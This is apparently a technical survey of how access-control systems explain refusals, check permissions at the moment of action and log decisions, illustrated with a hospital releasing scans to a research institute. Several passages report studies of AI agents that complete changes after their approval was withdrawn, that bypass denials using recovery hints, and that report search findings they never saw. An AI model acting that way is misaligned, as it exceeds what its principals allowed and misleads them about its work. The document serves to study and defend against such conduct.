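In Koshutanski and Massacci's algorithm, the responder also records which credentials the requester has declined to show. If the institute won't show its accreditation, the responder leaves it out of the next search and finds the contract instead. If the institute won't show that either, the responder denies the request. The responder can also ask for less sensitive credentials first and reveal its other requirements later.

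A separate disclosure policy determines which credentials go into H. If the hospital keeps both routes to access secret, the search finds nothing and the hospital refuses, even though an institute that sent its contract without being asked would get the scans. A requester denied by this algorithm might therefore have gained access with the right credential.

According to Becker and Nanz, their earlier work assumed that the responder knows in advance every name that could appear in a credential. That is unrealistic when authority passes through strangers. Their newer method can leave names open. In one example, Alice submits a long job to a computing cluster and knows that some machine there will need to read her file, but not which one. The method returns a template in which Alice delegates her access to someone, who then delegates it to the machine. Alice fills in the cluster's scheduling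 service as the intermediary, and the service fills in the machine later.

Open names can make the search endless, because a chain with any number of intermediaries is a valid answer. The researchers suggest either capping the number of missing facts or checking the rules in advance for the pattern that causes this. *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering* (Becker, Mackay and Dillaway, 2009) later used abduction to specify all the missing credentials at once, so a requester can collect them in a single pass without going back to the responder.

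The same search helps administrators find loopholes. In another of Becker and Nanz's examples, a health service doesn't want patients to read their own psychiatric notes without professional guidance. An administrator asks what would let a patient do so, and the search finds that a patient could if she were also a certified psychiatrist and had consented to being treated by herself. The only other route it finds is for someone to reclassify psychiatry as a non-sensitive subject, and the researchers' proofs guarantee that there are no more.

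### Suggesting a change to the request

A request for 24 months will fail unless the period changes, whatever facts the requester adds. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) searches for such changes. It arranges a policy as a tree in which each level tests one attribute. Starting from the point where the request failed, it looks for nearby branches that end in a permit and adds up a penalty for each attribute the requester would have to change.

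The organisation sets these costs. By default, changing circumstances such as the time of day has a low cost, and changing properties of the resource has a high one. The hospital might give a shorter retention period a cost of 5, accreditation 60 and a joint research contract 90. An unaccredited institute that asks for 24 months would then learn that it should shorten the period and get accredited, for a total of 65. Shortening the period and signing a contract would total 95.

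The lowest-cost change isn't always sensible. In the paper's example, a manager in the personnel department with medium clearance can't get access, because the rule for managers requires low clearance. One suggestion is to lower the manager's clearance, at a cost of 70. Another is to move the manager to the finance department, at a cost of 50, although none of the three rules printed in the paper would permit access after that change either. Software that follows such suggestions literally could make these odd changes.

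The hospital should leave attributes that the requester declares about itself out of its suggestions unless it can verify them. An institute can change its stated purpose by typing a different word, so a search for easy changes would tend to return that one.

Chowdary and Sural tested the method on two artificial policies and a small healthcare policy. With hard-to-change attributes near the top of the tree, it found a suggestion for every refused healthcare request, with an average of 1.4 changes. It also always found one on the larger artificial policy, but the average was four changes, which is a lot to ask of a requester. On that policy, trying easy changes first worked as well as searching everything and took 2.4 milliseconds instead of 29.6.

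The arrangement of the tree mattered more than the search method. On the other artificial policy, a tree built in the usual way, by splitting the rules as evenly as possible, gave no suggestions within the search limits. A tree with hard-to-change attributes at the top gave suggestions for 95% of refused requests.

### Explaining why the proof failed

A "why not" explanation reports where each rule failed. *The REWERSE View on Policies* (Bonatti, 2005) gives the example of a website that lets people download a paper if it is public, or if they have logged in and either have a subscription or have paid. The policy writer attaches a short phrase to each condition, such as "User has paid for Resource". When a check fails, the software can use these phrases to tell the user first that it can't prove the download is allowed, and then which rules didn't apply. It can also list what the user could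 do instead.

In a later version that Becker and Nanz describe, users can browse a graph of the failed proof. To save computing time, the software doesn't search for the facts that would complete the proof. The explanation is therefore less direct than an abductive one, but it can cover more kinds of failure. For the accredited institute that asks for 24 months, the graph could show that the accreditation condition held and the retention condition didn't, even though no additional credential would help.

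Bonatti, Ding and colleagues (2006) summed up the aim of this work in the principle that a secure cooperative system should almost "never say no", but should explain what is missing and help the user obtain permission. The hospital can apply this principle to accreditation but not to consent, because helping the institute obtain the 800 missing consents could mean pressing patients who have already declined.

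Bonatti, Ioffredo and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced Queries and Explanations*, study why one policy doesn't comply with another. Such an explanation could help even before a request arrives, since the hospital could compare the institute's declared data policy with a patient's consent and report any mismatch.

### Naming one rule when several would refuse

If an unaccredited institute asks for 24 months, two rules block its request. The refusal message should list both, but a hospital that wants to count refusals by cause has to assign each refusal to a single rule.

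In *RuntimeTickets*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) faced this problem in a system for Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. The host, the party that runs the agent, grants a general set of permissions, and each task gets a narrower set called a ticket. The ticket's rules require everything the agent sends out to go to the right recipient, contain the right kind of object and keep the total within a limit.

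The system attributes a refusal in two steps:

1. It determines whether the request was outside the host's general permissions, over the host's budget or against a rule of the ticket.
2. If several ticket rules refuse the request, it ignores the rule about the object and checks whether another rule still refuses. If so, the first such rule in a fixed order counts as the cause. If not, the object rule does.

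The first step matters because the raw log entry is the same whether the host never granted a permission or the ticket left it out. Only the host can extend a permission it never granted, but a different ticket might be enough if the permission was only missing from the ticket.

In tests with malicious and harmless Skills, Gao and colleagues counted 1,473 refusals. Of these, 798 concerned requests outside the host's permissions and 675 were based on the tickets. Of the ticket refusals, 396 concerned the object, 206 concerned a permission missing from the ticket and 73 concerned the amount.

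With this method, anyone who has the ticket's terms and the record of the run can recompute these counts. But the counts partly depend on how the rules are ranked. A request that had the wrong object and also exceeded the limit is recorded only under the amount, so the count of 396 understates how often the object was wrong. Two hospitals with identical refusals could publish different statistics if they ranked their rules differently.

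### What a reason reveals

A full explanation reveals to the requester how the policy works. If the hospital lists every route to access, an outsider learns which accreditations it accepts, who it treats as a partner and which credential would be most worth stealing.

Reasons can also expose people who aren't part of the conversation. "Patient 3 has not consented" reveals both that this person was a patient and what they decided. Giving only the total is safer, unless the institute can choose whose scans it asks about. Suppose it asks for 5,000 scans and learns that 4,200 are available, then asks again without one patient. That patient had consented if the total falls to 4,199, but not if it stays at 4,200. The hospital could avoid this by rounding the numbers or refusing requests that differ by only a few patients.

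Kapadia and Sampemane (2004), in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, proposed a way to limit the feedback given about a refusal. They focused especially on permissions that depend on circumstances such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, which users can hardly guess. Their system, Know, represents the access policy as a decision diagram, which tests one yes-or-no condition after another. Cost functions help it choose relevant feedback, and a second policy, or meta-policy, determines what it may reveal about the first.

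At the hospital, such a system might have these options for an institute that has shown nothing (the costs are invented):

| Way to get access | Cost to the institute | May the hospital reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Join a confidential study that already has access | 20 | No |
| Show accreditation | 60 | Yes |
| Sign a joint research contract | 90 | Yes |

The hospital would suggest accreditation. The institute would get advice it can use, though not the easiest option, and wouldn't learn that the study exists. Becker and Nanz mention a simpler but cruder method, in which whoever writes the policy marks the conditions that must never appear in an explanation.

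To measure the effect of such secrecy, Chowdary and Sural hid a growing share of the conditions in one of their artificial policies and counted how many refused requests still got a suggestion.

| Conditions that the system may reveal | Refusals with a suggestion | Average cost of the suggested changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 187 |
| 80% | 100% | 203 |
| 70% | 82% | 255 |
| 60% | 59% | 285 |
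| 50% | 53% | 301 |
| 40% | 13% | 301 |
| 30% or less | 0% | – |

Hiding a fifth of the conditions did little harm here, but hiding half left almost half of the refusals unexplained and made the remaining suggestions harder to follow. The figures would differ elsewhere. The hospital would lose fewer explanations by hiding only a few conditions that rarely decide a request than by hiding the accreditation rule, which affects every outsider.

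Omitting an explanation can also leak information, as in credential exchanges. If the hospital normally gives reasons and omits them only when a confidential study is involved, a refusal without reasons suggests that there is such a study. To hide this, the hospital would also have to omit the reasons for some ordinary refusals.

### What a requester can learn from refusals

An agent that understands why a responder refuses can stop sending requests that are bound to fail. Suppose the institute's agent knows nothing about the hospital's rules, asks for 24 months and omits its accreditation. The hospital refuses without giving a reason. The agent shortens the period to 12 months and is refused again. It then goes back to 24 months, adds the accreditation and is refused a third time. The request needed both corrections, but because the agent tried them separately, it might wrongly conclude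 that neither mattered.

Four possible faults in a request give 2⁴ = 16 combinations to consider. A refusal that lists both grounds would let the agent succeed on its second attempt.

A single numerical limit is much easier to discover, even when refusals give no reasons. If the agent knows that the limit is a whole number from 1 to 60 months and that everything else is in order, it can ask for 30 months, then 15 or 45 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Six requests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64. Hiding the 12-month limit would delay honest institutes and give little protection against a persistent one, unless the hospital restricted the number of attempts. The hospital has better reason to hide conditions that are hard to guess, such as the existence of a particular study.

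What an agent learns from one hospital may not apply at another, so the agent should store the responder's name and the expiry date with each stated reason for refusal.

### How coding agents react to bare refusals

Few of these methods assume that the requester is a language model, which may ignore a clear explanation or react to a vague one in unexpected ways. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied refusals that give no reason by running 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks under three security policies. The loosest gave the agents full control of their environment. The middle one removed administrator rights. The strictest also limited network access to a list of approved sites and made most of the file system read-only. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which appeared only as ordinary error messages, such as a bare HTTP 403.

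Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy, but the size of both changes varied between agents. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, while its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents may be due to chance.

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. The table covers the other 82.

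| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents almost never gave up when they met a restriction. Runs that hit the network block had 10.5 refused connections on average, compared with 1.4 refusals in runs that hit the privilege limits.

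The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks and read the 200 runs under the strictest policy. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, nearly always because the agent built a replacement for whatever it couldn't get, for example by compiling tools from source code. Its success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

Persistence was often useful here, since the tasks were still possible. But it would be wasteful for the institute's agent to spend hours trying to obtain scans that the hospital will never release. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test explained refusals, so their results can't show how much of the extra cost a good explanation would have saved.

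### How search agents react to explained refusals

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) compares refusals with and without an explanation. Ordinary search tools return their best matches even when none of them answers the question. For 557 questions, the researchers removed the passages containing the answers from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Agents then searched the collection with either the ordinary tool or one that refused. The explanation was that the tool had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the answer.

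Three agents, running on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly accepted this. They abstained in 83.7% of the unanswerable cases, for example by answering "unknown", up from 24.4% with the ordinary tool. Their rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%.

The wording also affected how often the agents abstained. For two of these agents, the table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each abstained, averaged over the two question sets.

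| What the search tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 14% | 28% |
| Irrelevant passages with a warning of low confidence | 18% | 29% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 90% | 50% |
| The code and an explanation | 94% | 57% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to rephrase or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% |

Most of the improvement came from the refusal itself. The explanation added only 4 points for Qwen3-8B and 8 for Haiku, while advice on what to do next added another 23 for Haiku. The warning hardly helped, apparently because the agents still relied on the passages in front of them. For the hospital, this suggests that the `retry` field may influence an agent's behaviour more than a careful explanation of the refusal.

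Three other agents barely changed. Search-R1, a model trained to search and rewarded only for correct answers, still abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained in 3.2% of cases, up from 1.4%, and often answered from memory. An instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, had a larger effect, raising their abstention rate to 17.3% with the ordinary search tool.

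A model that answers from memory isn't necessarily disobeying, because the tool reported that it had found nothing and didn't forbid an answer. The two Claude models were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions. But when access is refused, the institute's agent can't answer from memory, because it has never seen the scans. If it behaved like Search-R1, it might report results from them anyway, so the institute should check that the files arrived.

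Advice in a refusal also carries a risk. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery hints can lead agents to bypass a denial.

Agents that accept refusals also accept mistaken ones. In the main comparison, Chandradevan and colleagues made the tool refuse exactly when the answer was missing, but a real tool has to estimate whether it is. When a language model judged the search results instead, the tool refused at least once on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A compliant agent then gives up on an answer that was available. If the hospital wrongly refused an accredited institute, a stated reason such as "accreditation expired" would at least give the institute a specific claim to check and dispute.

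## What a refusal or a withdrawn permission does to a shared workflow

Before the hospital can send any scans, it may have to approve the release, remove the patients' names and check the result. Each step may fall to a different agent with its own local policy, so one agent's refusal can block steps that the other agents have not refused.

### Checking in advance whether the work can be finished

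Computer scientists call this the workflow satisfiability problem. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, describe a workflow by its steps S, the users U who could take them, a list A of who may take which step, and a set C of constraints on combinations. A plan π assigns one user to each step:

π: S → U

A plan is valid if A allows every assignment and the plan meets every constraint. The workflow is satisfiable if a valid plan exists. In the paper's purchasing example, one constraint is that the person who signs for delivered goods may not also countersign.

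Suppose the hospital's ethics office or its records office may approve the release. Only the imaging lab may remove the names, and either the records office or the imaging lab may check the result. These permissions give four possible plans, before applying the rule that the checker must not have taken either of the other steps.

| Approves | Removes names | Checks | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics office | Imaging lab | Records office | Yes |
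| Ethics office | Imaging lab | Imaging lab | No, the lab checks its own work |
| Records office | Imaging lab | Records office | No, the same office approves and checks |
| Records office | Imaging lab | Imaging lab | No, the lab checks its own work |

If the ethics office refuses to approve, the first two rows are ruled out and the workflow cannot be completed, even though every step still has a department that is permitted to take it. A coordinator that replaced only the missing approver would give the approval step to the records office and discover the problem two steps later.

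A workflow can reach the same dead end without a refusal. If the records office approves simply because it answers first, nobody is left to do the check. A coordinator can avoid this by working out the remaining assignments again before it makes each one, with the finished steps held fixed.

Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. With n users and k steps, there are nᵏ plans to try. But most workflows have few steps, and Crampton and colleagues found a method whose running time, apart from smaller factors, grows with

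2ᵏ × (c + n²)

where c is the number of constraints. For 10 steps and 100 users, nᵏ is 10²⁰, while the second expression is about 10 million. The method works for constraints that limit which steps one user may combine. Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints*, proved that the problem also stays manageable for some rules about groups, which could cover a requirement that two approvals come from different organisations.

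When a workflow spans organisations, the weak point is A, the list of who can take each step. A coordinator may know who is entitled to take a step, but not who will refuse under a policy it can't see. A valid plan may therefore fail when someone assigned a step refuses. If the coordinator finds no valid plan even when it counts everyone entitled, it can trust that result, because refusals only remove candidates.

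A workflow can also include spare capacity for refusals. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (Fong, 2018) uses three kinds of resiliency defined by Wang and Li. A workflow has static resiliency for t users if it can still finish after any t users drop out before it starts. Decremental resiliency covers users who drop out during the work and don't return. Dynamic resiliency covers users who come and go, with at most t absent at any step.

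The hospital's workflow can't survive the loss of any of its three departments. If an audit office could also remove names and check results, the workflow would survive any single department dropping out for good, before or during the work. It could still fail if different departments were absent at different times. Suppose the ethics office is away for the first step, so the records office approves. The lab is away for the second and third, so the audit office removes the names, and nobody else is left to check. (The model doesn't let the hospital wait for the lab to return.)

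Testing for resiliency is harder than testing for satisfiability. Fong proved that static resiliency is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. The other two kinds are PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These tests also remove a user from every step, but an agent that refuses one step may accept another.

### Agreeing on one exact version

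A valid plan still needs the parties' agreement, and circumstances can change after they have agreed. Collaboration contracts, which Wang and colleagues proposed in November 2026 for agents in industry, have rules for both situations. In the main example, a buyer wants 100 units and has a budget of 1,000, but would accept 80 units. The supplier can deliver 90 at a price of 10 each, and a carrier offers a transport window. The contract forms in three stages:

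1. The agents exchange proposals until they have a complete draft that covers 90 units, transport, inspection, and payment after acceptance. The draft binds nobody, even if an agent has written "accept" in the conversation.
2. Each enterprise confirms the draft by its digest. If anyone changes a term, the digest changes and the earlier confirmations no longer count. The software works out whose confirmation it needs, so a proposal can't leave an enterprise off the list.
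3. Once every confirmation has arrived, the contract takes effect and the software records three commitments in a ledger: the supplier must deliver, the carrier must transport and the buyer must pay. The buyer's commitment exists from the start, although the payment falls due only after acceptance.

A road closure then threatens the delivery date, and the carrier proposes a later one. The carrier's amendment must state what happens to every outstanding commitment. Each commitment can continue unchanged, or end because the party has fulfilled it, has a valid excuse, has broken it or has been released from it. The software takes the list from its own ledger, because a carrier concerned with dates could easily forget a payment that isn't due yet.

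Let K be the outstanding commitments, μ the list of what happens to each, and h the digest. Version v + 1 replaces version v only if all of these hold:

current(v) ∧ valid(v + 1) ∧ complete(μ, K) ∧ confirmed(h(v + 1, μ))

The last term requires confirmation from every enterprise that must agree to the change. The table shows one way the talks could proceed under these rules.

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
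| The carrier proposes a later date | None; the original date still applies |
| The supplier confirms, and the buyer's agent reports that its decision is pending | None; "pending" is not consent |
| The carrier adds a fee for faster transport | The supplier's confirmation no longer counts, because the digest has changed |
| The buyer refuses the fee | The old contract stays in force, including the original date |
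| The carrier drops the fee, and everyone confirms the new text | Version 2 replaces version 1 in a single operation |

If the buyer refuses and the talks end there, the carrier still owes delivery on the original date, even though the road remains closed. The contract's terms determine whether the closure excuses the carrier. The parties can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on options beforehand. For example, the original contract could allow the carrier a two-day extension after a confirmed disruption, so that no new contract is needed.

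An enterprise that withdraws its agent's permission is still bound by what it has promised. If the supplier's agent loses the right to release goods, the supplier still owes 90 units and must restore the permission, deliver another way, or use whatever exit the contract provides.

### How well collaboration contracts worked in tests

Wang and colleagues tested the design with simulated enterprises and an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In their main experiment, they removed one safeguard at a time and ran the same cases with and without it. Each comparison had 50 ordinary cases and 50 with a trap, such as an amendment that leaves out an obligation. An outcome was correct if every obligation ended as the case required. The table covers the cases with traps.

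| Safeguard removed | Correct with all safeguards | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the list of outstanding obligations from the ledger | 37 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Counting obligations that aren't due yet | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Changing old and new obligations in one operation | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Requiring every affected party to sign before closing | 31 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| The first, third and fourth together, plus checks on where evidence came from | 30 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

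The clearest result in the contracts' favour is in the first row, where 74% of outcomes were correct with the ledger check and 32% without it. In the ordinary cases, agents got 30 of 50 right with or without the check, so it did no measurable harm there. In a smaller follow-up with 10 trap cases, agents got 9 right in each version.

The difference in the second row is in the opposite direction and is unlikely to be due to chance. The records lack enough detail to tell whether the safeguard blocked legitimate progress or its absence allowed unsafe shortcuts. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

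A follow-up on the second safeguard shows how one faulty request can make a whole workflow fail. In all 40 runs, the agents' first request for confirmation of a new freight payment named the buyer as the payee, while most of their draft contracts named the carrier. The software rejected the mismatch. The simulated enterprise issued each confirmation only once, so the agents couldn't get a corrected one, and all 40 runs failed. A responder that refuses a faulty request should therefore allow a corrected one.

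Agents also struggled to write valid amendments. In another test, they submitted 62 and the software accepted one. Of the rest, 45 gave an obligation an outcome that the rules don't recognise. A typical one was "postponement", an obvious choice after a road closure, but the rules treat a new date as a new obligation that replaces the old one.

The largest comparison tested the contract software and a version assembled from separate modules on 477 cases. They produced 53 and 54 correct outcomes, about 11% each. In more than 90% of runs, the agents never attempted the action the case was meant to test. They often couldn't get everyone to confirm the same text. With the contract software, missing confirmations kept a contract from starting in 280 of the 477 runs.

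A guard that only blocks forbidden actions can do better than the contract system. In a simulation of complex purchasing, the guard safely completed 71.5% of the feasible orders, compared with 52.4% for the contract system. In complex manufacturing, where more can go wrong after work begins, the contract system did better, at 74.7% compared with 47.3% for the guard.

Three agents completed the whole process once, from the first proposal through an amended contract to a signed closure. Their first contract took effect one time step before its delivery deadline, but transport took two, so the first shipment was bound to be late. The buyer later waived the delay, and the remaining goods arrived on time by another route. The researchers had kept adjusting the system until a run succeeded, so this run shows that the process can work but not how often. None of the tests involved real companies,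 whose staff may take days to approve a change.

### When permission lapses before the action takes effect

An agent may read an approval, spend an hour preparing the work, and act after someone has withdrawn the approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant with a report queued to send, where a withdrawn approval or a change in the recipient's contact details may invalidate the message.

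*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, which checks permission at the last moment when the system can still withhold the action. The check requires at least one complete and current justification for exactly that action.

| Part | What it could mean for the hospital's transfer |
|---|---|
| Grant | The official's approval still stands |
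| Premises | The list of consents is the version that the official saw |
| Dependencies | The lab has finished removing the names |
| Binding | The transfer contains the approved scans and goes to the approved institute |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this part of the workflow |

If C is the set of justifications that the agent can present for an action x, the rule is:

authorised(x) = some J in C is valid for x

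Before releasing a list of scans, a program must check that a single approval is both still in force and for the current version. Suppose one official approves version 7 of the list. A patient then withdraws consent, which produces version 8. A second official approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval, while the first official's approval of version 7 stays on file. If the program checks separately whether an approval is in force and whether version 8 is current, both checks pass, and it releases version 8 even though no remaining approval covers it.

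Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval didn't cover what the agent then did. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script. Most of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and they don't show how often such failures happen.

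To see how agents react when an approval or its conditions change, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on simulated services. The instructions let the agent make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice with its next result, or had a tool to check the status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authorisation when the service itself didn't check, out of 36 runs unless otherwise stated.

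| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

(Anthropic's interface refused to process some of Fable's runs, so its figures cover only the runs it answered.)

Without a signal, the models could have detected only 14 of the 36 changes using their ordinary tools. Even in those 14 cases, GPT made 8 unauthorised changes and Sonnet made 9. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models used it in half of their runs or fewer. The hospital should therefore send notices of withdrawn permissions instead of expecting the institute's agent to ask.

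The service that carries out the action has to make the final check itself, because a notice can come too late. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the final change together with its preparation, before any notice could arrive. An owner can also withdraw approval after the agent last checks.

### A final check at the moment of action

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is CommitGate, a program that sits in front of that service. It collects signed statements from the owner of each fact, so the agent can't supply its own, and picks one complete justification. The service then checks again in the same indivisible operation that makes the change, so an approval can't lapse between the check and the change. In tests on three systems, rechecking only the resource let through 9 of 12 unauthorised changes. The full check stopped all 12 and still allowed all 12 authorised ones.

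A single operation can't cover an approval held by one organisation and data held by another. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation, a permission that works once, for one exact action, and soon expires. The service holding the data uses it up as it makes the change. If the reservation lasts for τ seconds and each clock may be off by ε, the latest possible use is

τ + 2ε seconds after issue

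A reservation still works until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval. A short lifetime limits this risk but leads to more failed attempts. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none could use a reservation within 100 milliseconds, but more than 95% could when each worker had its own process and they were changing different records. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

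The check is only as reliable as the rules it applies. Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that the design never allows an unauthorised change, but the proof assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact, the issuers are honest and no change can bypass the check. The test results were perfect partly because the service and the scoring applied the same rule.

A rule that is too broad also blocks legitimate work. In one test, an approver had accepted two changes for the same version of a record, and each of the five models grouped them. The first change created a new version, so the check refused the second. The hospital would have this problem if its approval covered the whole list of scans as one version, because any withdrawn consent would create a new version of the list.

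Even a perfect permission check can't retrieve information that has already been sent. Suppose the hospital sends the 4,200 scans in 42 batches of 100 and checks permissions before each batch. If a patient withdraws consent after the tenth batch, the hospital can hold back that patient's scan only if it is in one of the remaining 32 batches.

### Retrying, rerouting, narrowing, escalating or stopping

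When one agent refuses a step, the agent that coordinates the workflow has five main responses.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The obstacle was temporary, or the agent has corrected the request | The lab has now removed the names | Doing the same thing twice |
| Reroute | Another party may take the step | The audit office checks instead of the records office | Getting around a refusal that should have been final |
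| Narrow the task | The refusal covers only part of the request | The institute takes 4,200 scans instead of 5,000 | A result too small to be useful |
| Escalate | A person has the authority that the agent lacks | An official decides on an exception to the 12-month limit | Other permissions lapse during the wait |
| Stop | No authorised route is left | The patient has withdrawn consent | Unfinished work and unmet obligations |

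Before retrying, the agent has to know whether the first attempt took effect. If the acknowledgement is lost, the attempt looks like a failure even if the report went out, and sending it again could deliver it twice. A single-use reservation prevents the duplicate because the service rejects the second use. The agent should also find out what changed. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with the LangChain framework, Qwen repeated refused changes and finished three of five tasks it could still complete with authorisation. The other models usually read the current state first, and each finished four or five of six.

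Whether the agent may reroute the request depends on whose permission the step needs. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, separates actions that all the relevant principals must permit from those that any one of them can permit. A purchase may need approval from the requester, the manager and the finance department, so each has a veto. An emergency exception may need approval from only one senior clinician, so another can step in if the first is unavailable. Under *SARC*, every relevant principal must permit an action unless the designer has declared otherwise. This default is safer because, without it, an agent could keep asking until somebody said yes.

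If rerouting is allowed, the coordinator can remove the refused assignment from the list A and solve the workflow problem again, which may produce several valid plans. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) weights each assignment by how likely the user is to be unavailable. With these weights, the coordinator could choose the plan least likely to fail. Agents could instead weight assignments by the likelihood of a refusal, if they have dealt with the other parties often enough to estimate it.

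Santos-Grueiro also tested a reroute that the owner had approved in advance. Coding agents had to publish a bug fix, and their instructions named a separately approved test site as the fallback. The owner silently withdrew permission for the live version. After the service refused the live version, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. This worked because the fallback was already named and approved. In an earlier experiment, coding agents that met unexplained restrictions had no such fallback and built their own replacements.

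Narrowing the task changes what the other parties agreed to. If the collaboration contract covers 5,000 scans, the hospital's agent can't deliver 4,200 and treat the work as finished. The smaller number requires a new version of the contract and new confirmations. Later steps may also need to change, since a statistical analysis planned for 5,000 patients may not work with fewer.

Escalating a request to a person helps only if that person has the authority to grant the missing permission. No hospital official, for example, can consent for a patient. While the agent waits, the existing agreement and its deadlines still apply. If the person approves, the service should run the final check again, because other approvals may have lapsed.

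Models differ in how well they choose between continuing and stopping. In Santos-Grueiro's service tests with the final check in place, each model faced 108 runs in which something changed. It could still finish with authorisation in 42 of them, for example by completing a missing step, and had to stop in the other 66. GPT finished 30 of the 42, Gemma 27 and Qwen 9. Fable finished all 29 that its provider let it answer. Sonnet had made no unauthorised changes after a notice, but it finished only 16 of the 42.

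Stopping also takes work. Wang and colleagues point out that a supplier may have reserved capacity or ordered an inspection before the talks failed. A temporary reservation may expire by itself, but somebody may still have to pay for the inspection. The hospital's agent would have to cancel the remaining batches and tell the institute which scans it won't receive. The institute has to delete the scans it already holds only if the original agreement or the law requires it.

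## Recording refusals so that outsiders can check them

Long after the hospital's agent has refused to let the institute keep scans for 24 months, a privacy regulator might ask whether the hospital really refused, or the institute might suspect that a competitor was allowed 24 months. The hospital can show both of them its log, but it controls that log, so it could delete an entry, change a date or add a refusal that never took place.

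In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) objects to ordinary central logs because a dishonest or hacked operator can alter or omit entries without anyone noticing. For outsiders to trust the record, the hospital has to give up some of its control over it.

### From signatures to transparency logs

The hospital could start by signing each entry, so that nobody else could alter an entry or forge one in its name. But the hospital could still sign a different version later and discard the original.

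A hash chain makes this harder. A hash works like the digest in a refusal message: if the text changes, so does the hash. In Farley's format, each record can contain the hash of the whole previous record, including its signature:

link in record n + 1 = SHA-256(record n)

Suppose the hospital has a chain of 100 records and wants to change record 40. The hash stored in record 41 would no longer match, so the hospital would have to rewrite and re-sign records 41 to 100 as well. It has the key, so this would take only a moment. An outsider could detect the change only if they had kept a copy of the original record 40 or a later one. They also couldn't tell from the chain alone whether the hospital had cut records off the end.

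A transparency log puts the record in the hands of a third party. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe how such logs can work. Their architecture is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, and the IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a proposed standard. It was written for software supply chains but can carry other signed statements. The hospital would use it as follows:

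1. The hospital signs a statement, such as a refusal, and sends it to a transparency service.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which is itself in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement.

Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline, without downloading the log. A common design hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The receipt contains only the hashes needed to compute that final hash from one entry. In an example from the standard, the receipt for an entry in an eight-entry log contains three hashes, and with 2,000 entries it would contain at most 11.

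SCITT requires that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries, and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. A dishonest service could still try to show different people different versions of the sequence. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the final hashes they have received. The hospital can make such deception harder by registering each refusal with several services.

A receipt proves that the hospital made a statement, but not that the statement is true. It also doesn't show when the hospital decided, because the hospital may have registered the refusal days later. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an issuer can register some statements and not others, so they advise against accepting statements that lack a receipt from a trusted service. The institute could apply this rule to the refusals it receives, but not to answers the hospital sends to others.

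### Logging the attempt before the decision

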